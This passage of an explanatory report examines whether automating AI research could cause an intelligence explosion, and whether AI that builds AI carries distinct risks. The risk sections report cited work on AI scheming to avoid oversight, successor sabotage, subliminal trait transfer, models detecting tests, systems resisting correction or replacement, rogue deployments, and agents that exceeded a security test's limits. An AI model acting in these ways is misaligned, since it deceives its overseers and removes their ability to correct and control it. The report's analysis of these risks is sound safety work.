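How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Careful researchers can choose better experiments and run smaller ones, but perhaps only up to a point. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Extra labor can make up for missing compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

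They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They compared compute per employee with the price of labor relative to compute. If companies switch heavily to compute when it gets cheaper, labor and compute must be fairly good substitutes. This method gave σ = 2.58, which is high enough to allow an explosion.

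The other model counts experiments instead of raw compute and assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest models. Computing got much cheaper over the decade, but the newest models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the theory doesn't allow negative values. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

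The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This effectively holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio itself is also in doubt, because Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent.

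Even if σ is below 1, the limit on the speedup may be high. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, considers a value of about 0.83. With that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weights on labor and compute, the ceiling is 0.5^(σ/(σ−1)), which comes to about 32. But progress at 30 times today's pace would fit a year's work into 12 days, which would ordinarily count as an intelligence explosion. At σ = 0.5, the same formula gives a ceiling of only 2, so whether a compute bottleneck would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how far σ is below 1.

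Better software might also ease the bottleneck. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, a company can test twice as many ideas on the same chips. This gain disappears if experiments must keep up with the newest models, because the same method makes those models larger in effect too. Learning more from small experiments would help even then. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and AI systems may get better at it.

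### Tasks that resist automation

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that goes to the part in question, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI takes over 90 percent of research work (p = 0.9) and does it ten times as fast (s = 10), the whole gets 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90 percent instantly, the whole would get only 10 times as fast, because people would still need as long as before for the rest.

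The limit stays at 10 only if people keep a tenth of the work. It rises to 20 when their share falls to 5 percent and to 100 when it falls to 1 percent. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly that share shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model in which better technology both gets more research out of each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. This result is a mathematical condition, and as GovAI points out, no one has data on which research tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will slow progress.

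The list of tasks may also grow. At the Georgetown workshop, Toner and colleagues recorded an "expanding pie" view that people will keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work AI can't yet do. If so, research could move very fast with people still central to it.

Amdahl's law applies to the software as well as to the researchers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a model that uses compute for two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, even perfecting the improvable one only halves the total. Some components also have little room for improvement. If a low-level program already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, such as making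 existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of networks. They predict "growth spurts", periods when AI rapidly improves one component until another limits further progress.

### Data and training time

A shortage of training data could also slow the loop. GovAI cites a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Expert demonstrations help less once AI is better than the experts. In mathematics and coding, companies get around this by training models on their own attempts, which a program scores. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the results improve.

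Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is actually progress in data, and other work finding that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. They consider better filtering of existing text a one-time gain, while agents could keep building new practice tasks.

Training also takes time. The longest runs now last three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't make a run finish sooner once it has started. At ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double roughly every two weeks. A three-month run would then span between six and seven doublings, so by the end its methods would be about a hundred times less efficient than the newest ones. A company would be better off with much shorter runs, and better methods would make these possible. Forethought's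 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* relies on this, arguing that efficiency gains could keep shortening experiments and training runs. Companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one. No one knows how far either approach can go.

Ord's paper shows why these delays matter. In the simple model, when r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With r at 1.9 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, software would become infinitely good after about 16 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen.

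The infinity appears because the equations treat improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI system has to finish an improvement before the improved system can start on the next. Ord calls the time one round of improvement takes the generation time. It ranges from seconds for an agent rewriting its own tools, to months for a better training process, to decades for a new way of making chips. Ord proves that, however large the gain from each round, capability can reach infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If there is a minimum generation time, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't reach infinity in finite time. Rounds that take seconds change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects improvements of this kind to run out quickly.

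Ord therefore thinks it more plausible that progress starts at the human-driven pace and accelerates as machines take over and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can fall no further, progress continues at a steady, much higher rate until it nears some limit. This gives little reassurance about the period before that limit, because even a tenfold speedup would mean that each year brought as much progress as a decade at the human-driven pace.

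### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the numbers of people and chips stayed fixed. In their model it would if

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better software > 1

The return to research is the same ratio as r, except that the paper counts experiment compute and running AI researchers as research effort, along with human labor. The paper sets this return at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and takes the last factor to be about 6.5. The middle factor therefore has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index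 has to make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 along with Claude Code. If Anthropic's researchers had become four times as productive over those 16 points, each point would have raised their productivity by about 9 percent. At 15 percent per point, they would have become about nine times as productive. Since the fourfold figure comes from staff estimates and is probably too high, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period. They add that the gain per point appears to be rising.

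The conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. One of the listed estimates is that software efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. Changing only that input would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would pass the test. An estimate of 2.5-fold would raise the threshold to about 18 percent. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than software is improving, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher.

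Better measurements would help, but Ord doubts that they could settle whether growth will eventually explode. That depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, and researchers can only measure the part they have already seen. However strong the loop looks now, it could later strengthen or run into a limit. Near the threshold, small measurement errors lead to completely different forecasts. Ord suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the loop is getting shorter.

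Experiments could measure some of the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute and comparing their results. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Chips and money

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed supply of chips, but AI could also speed up the growth of that supply. AI systems can help design better chips, and they earn money that companies use to buy more of them. In rough estimates, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the software loop alone about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration, better chip technology about 65 percent, and greater chip production about 80 percent. The two chip loops, which it considers more likely to work, are also slower because they involve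 factories. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Ord's objection applies to that infinite result, but the simulation shows how much a little automation in other sectors can add.

The part of this loop that runs through the wider economy still looks weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. AI companies have not had to wait for such effects, because investors expecting future profits pay for much of their compute. Local opposition can also block data centers, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

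### Why the experts still disagree

Toner and colleagues held their workshop over a day and a half in July 2025, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Almost everyone agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should start preparing for one. They also agreed that better data on how companies use AI in their research would be valuable.

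They disagreed about how likely an explosion was. Of those with strong views, one group expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still short of people in at least some important areas. Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence might not bring the groups together, because each could explain away what the other found convincing. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, the second group saw a sign of limited intelligence, while the first blamed poor software tools that would soon be fixed. When AI took over more research tasks, the first group saw a growing advantage. The second replied that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them quickly only meant reaching the next obstacle sooner.

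Evidence from 2026 has narrowed the dispute somewhat. AI has kept taking on longer tasks, and METR's finding of a faster pace at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the view that AI tools make little difference to research. But both groups could have predicted a doubling, because the skeptics' argument is about what happens when the easily checked work runs out.

### Whether medical AI has a similar loop

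AI research has a direct feedback loop because the AI systems it produces can write code, run experiments and train models. A drug discovered by an AI system helps patients but can't do any of this work, so discovering it doesn't directly make the system better at finding drugs.

Medical AI has a weaker form of feedback, since each laboratory result can serve as training data for the next model. But biology often needs slow, expensive physical experiments, and the outcome of one determines what to try next. Robotic laboratories can shorten this cycle, and simulations can replace some experiments. Neither yet removes the wait for living things to respond, which in medicine can mean a clinical trial lasting years.

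AI products can also speed up AI development by earning money. A company that sells medical AI can spend its profits on compute for building better models. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, a loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link makes the whole loop weak. Suppose, with invented figures, that medicine brings in 5 percent of an AI company's revenue and that this income rises in proportion to the quality of its medical models. Making those models 10 percent better adds half a percent to total revenue. Even if the company spends all the extra revenue on chips, it gets only slightly more compute. Any other profitable product would help in the same way.

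The oldest feedback loop of this kind is human population growth. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the human population grew faster the larger it was. One explanation is that more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people. Medicine contributes by keeping people alive, some of whom become researchers. But each cycle of this loop takes a human generation, which is a hundred times as long as a three-month training run.

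Other external goods contribute more directly to AI research. A mathematical result can lead to a faster algorithm, and cheaper energy makes it easier to run more chips. A better general model can also make a better medical one, so medicine benefits from the loop but does little to speed it up.

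## Dangers particular to AI that builds AI

Many AI researchers see this loop as a danger. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, cites interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But any powerful AI system can be dangerous. To decide what to study, safety researchers need to compare AI that builds AI with an equally capable system that works on medicine or mathematics. The argument that building AI is the more dangerous use has four premises:

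1. Pace: dangerous abilities arrive faster than laws and defenses can adapt.
2. Inheritance: a fault in one generation of AI systems can pass into the next.
3. Secrecy: companies use their strongest systems internally before outsiders test them.
4. Power: whoever runs the cycle may outgrow the checks on them.

Each premise has to hold more strongly for AI R&D than for other work. If a medical system would pose the same danger, the danger is a reason to study powerful AI in general.

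### Abilities that arrive before the defenses

If AI doubles the speed of AI research, every ability of future models arrives sooner, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks, whereas doubling the speed of drug discovery gives doctors more drugs to test. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing group Apollo Research, gives an example in which algorithms get three times as efficient every year and AI raises this to nine times. A year's worth of progress would then take six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. METR estimated a similar doubling of pace for Anthropic.

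When AI speeds up AI development, laws and safety measures don't automatically speed up too. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls the result "adaptation lag". The paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, estimates that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If development ran twice as fast, companies would make four years' worth of progress in two years. Their own testing may fall behind too. As Stix and colleagues point out, a company has a strong incentive to hand its research to a better model as soon as one is ready, which leaves little time to examine the model.

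Faster AI research could also bring better defenses sooner. GovAI considers this most plausible in digital fields such as cybersecurity, where attack and defense can both keep pace with AI. Elsewhere, defenses often depend on factories, deliveries and people's cooperation, which AI speeds up much less. A dangerous ability may also be discovered before the safeguard against it. But AI may surpass people in a few narrow fields long before it does so generally, which would give society more time.

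Lermen is more pessimistic because capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research. An agent that tries to improve a model's coding can see at once whether the score went up, but honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define, let alone score. Automation might therefore speed up the development of dangerous abilities much more than it speeds up alignment research.

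People also have to supervise this work. Lermen imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens per second, or almost a trillion per day. A thousand people who read full time at 250 words per minute get through about 86 million words per day, averaged over the week. The agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. If the world's AI compute keeps doubling every seven months and the number of agents grows with it, the ratio reaches about a million to one after four years.

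The starting ratio is probably too high, because the figure of 1,000 tokens per second comes from a chipmaker's speed record. In the test behind GovAI's estimate of an AI workforce, models averaged roughly 17 tokens per second. At that rate, the agents write only about 175 times as much as the people can read. Supervisors of human researchers don't read every thought either; they read results and ask questions.

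Even at 175 to one, though, the supervisors would depend on summaries, and AI systems would probably write those. Another AI system can check on an agent by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. But models don't always write down their real reasoning, and some researchers are developing models that reason without readable text. Lermen notes that an automated researcher might adopt such methods to be more efficient. People also tend to check less carefully once the first few rounds of work look fine.

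The weight of the argument about pace depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If research becomes ten times as fast, governments could face several years' worth of new abilities within months. If it only doubles in speed, AI that builds AI adds to a problem that growing supplies of compute would cause anyway.

### Faults that pass to the next generation

A faulty medical AI system may propose a bad drug, but clinical trials have a good chance of catching the mistake. A fault in a system that builds AI can pass to its successor, which then helps to build the next one. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank IAPS, an AI system can pass on a fault through the training text it writes, the practice tasks it designs, the training code it edits or the grades it gives other models' answers.

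OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins oddly often. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin". The scoring system used to train that personality favored answers with creature words. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and many examples with goblins and gremlins ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5.

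OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it. The case shows that a fault can pass between generations and that a company can trace and repair it, though the repair can come one generation late. However, the goblins were easy to notice, and the models did nothing to hide them.

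Scheming would be much harder to catch in an AI system that builds AI. A system schemes if it strategically pursues a hidden objective. Stix and colleagues describe how scheming might develop in a system whose task is to improve AI research. At first the system cuts training costs to a third, so the company gives it more resources and freedom. Then ethics reviews and arguments about its goals start to slow it down. Whenever it quietly works around a rule and gets better results, training reinforces that behavior, until avoiding oversight becomes a stable habit.

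An AI that builds other AI could put its own goals into training data, falsify safety experiments, or fail to report bad behavior in the models it grades. Acharya and Delaney call the corruption of later models "successor sabotage" in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*. These dangers are mostly predictions. In 2025, Stix and colleagues could cite only incompetent scheming in controlled tests.

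Filtering the training data might not remove every fault. In an experiment known as subliminal learning, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it write only sequences of numbers. When they train a "student" model on those numbers, the student sometimes starts to love cats too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

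*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on instead. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model, which had learned from a teacher model that preferred wolves, mentioned wolves in up to 50 percent of its answers about favorite animals when given the same instructions as in training. Without instructions, it mentioned them in at most about 13 percent, compared with 9 percent before training.

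If these results carry over to larger models, hidden signals are a weak way for one generation of models to influence the next, and companies should worry more about ordinary errors in data and code. But the original experiments also found the effect in OpenAI's models, which Nief and colleagues could not examine because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its customers' training runs work.

### How the risk adds up over generations

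Suppose, purely for illustration, that each handover from one generation to the next has a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody detects. The chance of at least one such fault over 20 handovers is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

or about 33 percent. With one handover a year, this risk builds up over 20 years. With one a month, it takes less than two.

The formula treats handovers as independent, but a company is likely to use similar tests and training methods each time. In the extreme case, a method either fails at every handover or never fails, and the total risk stays at 2 percent however many handovers there are. The risk per handover may also change. The total is about 16 percent if that risk falls by a tenth each time because the tests improve, and about 70 percent if it rises by a tenth each time because the systems get harder to test.

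The formula also leaves out repair. Let c be the chance that a handover removes an existing fault, and let f be the chance that the current system has one. For the next system, the chance is

0.02 × (1 − f) + (1 − c) × f

With no repair, the system has a 33 percent chance of a fault after 20 handovers, as before. The chance falls to about 15 percent if c is 10 percent, and to about 4 percent if c is 50 percent. A company that is good at finding old faults can therefore tolerate some mistakes.

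But the chance that at least one system along the way has a fault is still 33 percent, so repair helps only if that system does no irreversible harm first. Lermen worries that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might resist correction and prevent its own replacement, so that the company could no longer go back to an earlier model, retrain or pause. Lermen's scenario assumes abilities well beyond today's systems, such as taking over other companies' data centers without setting off alarms.

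The value of c also depends on the type of fault. It was high for goblins but could be close to zero for scheming, because a scheming system might help to test its successor. Tests are also less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Mythos Preview, which covered the network's internal activity as well as the model's words. The model mentioned being in a test in only about 1 percent of transcripts, but in 29 percent its internal activity showed signs that it recognized a test. When Anthropic suppressed these signs, misbehavior increased modestly, so the model's ordinary test results were probably slightly too good.

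Some evidence suggests that repair can work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding examples of well-behaved AI to the training data lowered the rate of misaligned answers, regardless of the training stage at which they were added. Some of the test questions were directly about whether a model would try to preserve its purposes in its successors. But these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may choose the right answer and still behave badly in real work.

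*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats alignment as an evolutionary process, in which simulated models inherit traits and tests decide which models survive. In most cases, deceptive models with high scores came to dominate. No single remedy prevented this without greatly reducing performance, but combining better evaluators with continually adapted tests did. A simulation can't establish how real models will develop, but this one suggests that a fixed set of safety tests gets less useful with each generation.

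Of the four premises, inheritance is the most specific to AI R&D. A medical system normally does not help train its successor, so its faults have far fewer ways to spread.

### Strong systems that outsiders have not tested

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, the company also kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. More recent gaps look shorter. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

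A system in internal use may have weaker safeguards than the public version. For research, companies use "helpful-only" models, which don't refuse harmful requests. Stix and colleagues note that safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff who want the best tool may prefer to do without them. Companies also worry less about bad publicity when no customer sees the model. But Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is speculative.

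Most of these worries would apply equally to a secret medical model, but AI R&D adds two more. First, an automated AI researcher needs access to the company's code, its training systems and a lot of compute, whereas an agent that proposes drugs doesn't need access to the code that trains its successor. Second, a company with a model that greatly speeds up AI research has a strong reason not to sell it to competitors, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues.

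So far, competition seems to have mostly pushed companies to release models rather than keep them to themselves. Redwood Research thinks that companies now release models soon after training because their rivals would otherwise get ahead. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), says that a company earns back much of the cost of a leading model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs money. A company would keep a model to itself only if faster research were worth more than those sales.

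Safety concerns could also lengthen the time between a model's first internal use and its release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who say the gap between the power of AI and human control over it is widening dangerously fast. If a company decides a model is too dangerous to release but keeps using it for research, withholding it makes the public safer from misuse but also prevents most outside testers from examining it.

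AI companies sometimes let outsiders examine their internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. Participation was voluntary, and any company could withdraw without METR disclosing it. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of its judgement calls.

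Later in 2026, internal OpenAI agents went beyond the limits of a security test and broke into another company's systems. GovAI also points to reports of incidents from Anthropic and AISI. These failures happened during security testing, not AI R&D, so they are better evidence about the dangers of internal use than about the dangers of building AI.

A period of internal use can also improve security, because experts can use the new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get anything similar. AI Frontiers calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview, which it gave first to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

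### Power over the cycle

Courts, regulators, competitors and rival states can restrain a company or government only while it is not vastly more capable than they are. GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could create such a gap. A state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. A government that automates its main functions needs the cooperation of fewer people, which makes it easier to seize power or hold on to it.

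Stix and colleagues add that outsiders might not notice in time. A large expansion in compute is visible because it requires buildings, chips and electricity, but progress in software alone might leave no visible traces. The usual limits on corporate power could also fail. Workers can limit a company's power by striking, but the company can train its AI systems not to strike. A coup has traditionally required many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan, but a few people with privileged access to highly capable AI systems might be enough.

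Inheritance could make this worse. An employee might tamper with one model's training so that it secretly serves that employee and the loyalty persists in later generations. Stix and colleagues mention this possibility only in passing, but it shows how hidden faults and concentrated power could combine.

The main limit on a leading company's power is that other developers gain the same abilities. GovAI cites an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. At today's pace, a four-month lead gives a company little power over everyone else. But if the leader's research is moving ten times as fast, four months bring as much progress as 40 months do now. The followers might speed up too, especially if they get the same research tools, but the leader would still be much further ahead in ability than it is now.

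Clymer and colleagues warn that a stolen system that can do AI research may keep improving after the theft, even if the thieves have no large staff of experts. They therefore want companies to protect such systems even against very well-funded attackers. But the better a company guards its systems, the more everyone else must rely on the company to restrain itself. Deliberately spreading the technology has its own dangers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that wider access could reduce the concentration of power and strengthen defenses, but they still favor caution until society can withstand catastrophic attacks.

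A lead in general AI might make a company better at hacking, persuasion and military planning, whereas a lead in medical AI could make it very rich but wouldn't by itself improve those abilities. Concentration of power is therefore a danger particular to AI R&D, but only if progress gets fast enough for small leads to become large ones. If progress were twice as fast as it is today, a four-month lead would equal eight months of progress at today's pace, and rivals might still be able to catch up.

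### The case for worrying more about outward use

A good argument against giving these systems priority is that the same general models both build AI and do other work, so their faults can appear in either. A model that misreports the results of a training experiment may also misreport a patient's test results. If researchers make it more honest, both uses benefit. Dangerous abilities also carry over from one use to another. Lermen notes that Mythos is strong at both defending and attacking computer systems.

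This is a good reason not to study AI R&D in isolation. But a model's effects also depend on what it has access to. A dishonest model in a hospital can harm many patients, while the same model in a training pipeline can make later models dishonest too, including the ones that hospitals use. Whether later systems inherit a flaw therefore depends more on the model's access to their training and testing than on the model itself.

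Most of the recorded harm from AI has also come from its use outside AI R&D, including scams, deepfakes and cyberattacks. The evidence for dangers particular to AI R&D consists mostly of growth models, small experiments, simulations and the goblin incident. Outsiders can see failures in public products directly, but they usually learn about internal failures only if the company reports them, so the record probably underrepresents internal failures. Even so, people who suffer harm today have a stronger claim on safety researchers' attention than the four premises alone would suggest.

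Finally, a company can watch its own agents more closely than its customers' agents. It controls the computers, can record every action and can shut an agent down without breaking a contract. Customers expect privacy, and some try to get around the safeguards. If the company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, it can't take them back.

These advantages only help if the company uses them. Clymer and colleagues want developers to be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute, for instance to start a training run nobody approved. They also want people at the company to understand how it trains and tests its systems, and not to rely on AI to judge the safety evidence unless there are compelling reasons to trust that AI. They propose that developers meet these goals by the time agents automate most research and engineering. A company has reached that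 point when giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

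## Loss of human understanding

As AI does more of the work, people at AI companies will find it harder to keep the understanding that Clymer and colleagues call for. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Alan Chan of GovAI and 21 co-authors warn that people who are less involved in AI research could lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Discussions of the subject often mix these losses with two other problems. People may have more work to check than they have time to read, or they may be unable to understand it however long they spend on it.

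### Four kinds of loss

People run into the oddities of code as they write it, and someone who is handed only the finished result may miss the chance to see them. One Anthropic employee said in the spring of 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. Colleagues also see less of each other's work when they turn to AI for help. Another employee said that small favors between colleagues, such as help with getting a script to run, used to create "a little mutual awareness", and that asking Claude instead does not.

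Programmers elsewhere described something similar in the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without* (2026). They said that when they used AI, they reviewed less code, discussed fewer problems with colleagues and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. These are self-reports, but *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), which studied programmers at work, found that those with an AI assistant read code significantly less often. They tended to paste in the AI's code and run it to see if it worked, without trying to understand it. They also reported more positive feelings than programmers without AI, so people may not feel uncomfortable when they start to understand less.

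People have lost expertise when they still look at the work but can't judge it. When Claude found the faulty setting that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, it saved two or three days of work. An engineer doing that work would also have learned something about how the training system fails. Missing one such lesson hardly matters, but an engineer who misses nearly all of them may be unable to tell whether Claude's next diagnosis is correct.

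The volume of code makes it hard to review, even for experts who want to. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can check it. If a reviewer needed 45 minutes in 2024 to read what one engineer wrote in a day, reading eight times as much code would take six hours. The volume of code is also growing across the software industry. GitHub, the website that hosts much of the world's code, received about a billion sets of changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, roughly 14 times the 2025 rate.

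Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it goes into the shared codebase. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that this review would have caught about a third of them. That is a gain, since the company's engineers had missed all of those bugs. But Anthropic presents them as mistakes its engineers made, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote.

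Work is incomprehensible when people can't follow it even with enough time and skill. The standard example is a language model. An engineer can read every line of the program that trains the model, but the program produces an enormous set of numbers, and reading those tells the engineer almost nothing about why the model gives a particular answer. People never had this understanding, so they haven't lost it. They do understand the training method, but they could lose that understanding if AI systems began to invent methods that no person could follow.

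Each loss needs a different remedy. Requiring someone to read every change to the training code restores the opportunity to notice problems, but it doesn't give the reader the skill to spot them. Teaching reviewers restores skill but doesn't give them more time. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't make a neural network easier to understand. The losses can also make each other worse, since reviewers with a long queue may approve changes without reading them and so get less practice. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", which could reflect any of the four losses or several at once.

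### Experiments on skill

Researchers have studied the loss of expertise more directly than the other three. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 programmers. More than half had at least seven years of experience, but none had used Trio, a Python tool for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small coding tasks with it. Half had access to a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write a full, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that tested their understanding of Trio's concepts and their ability to read code that used it and find mistakes in that code.

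The programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a Scientific American overview of the research. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear about once in a hundred such trials. The group with AI also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on the questions about finding mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them on their own.

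The results also varied with how people used the assistant. Participants who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged between 24 and 39 percent, depending on the pattern of use. Those who asked about concepts or asked for explanations of the code averaged between 65 and 86 percent. But each pattern covered only two to seven people, and participants chose how to use the assistant. More curious programmers may have asked more questions, and perhaps would have learned more anyway.

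The trial applies best to new staff at an AI company, who have to learn unfamiliar code while agents are already changing it. It is much less informative about senior researchers who know the code well. It lasted about an hour and didn't test the harder judgements in AI research, such as whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, since people can hand over a task without working out what to ask. That seems likely, but their trial didn't test it.

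Experienced people may lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centers, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they performed without AI in the three months after.

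The study compared two periods and was not a randomized trial, so something else may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were rushed or tired.

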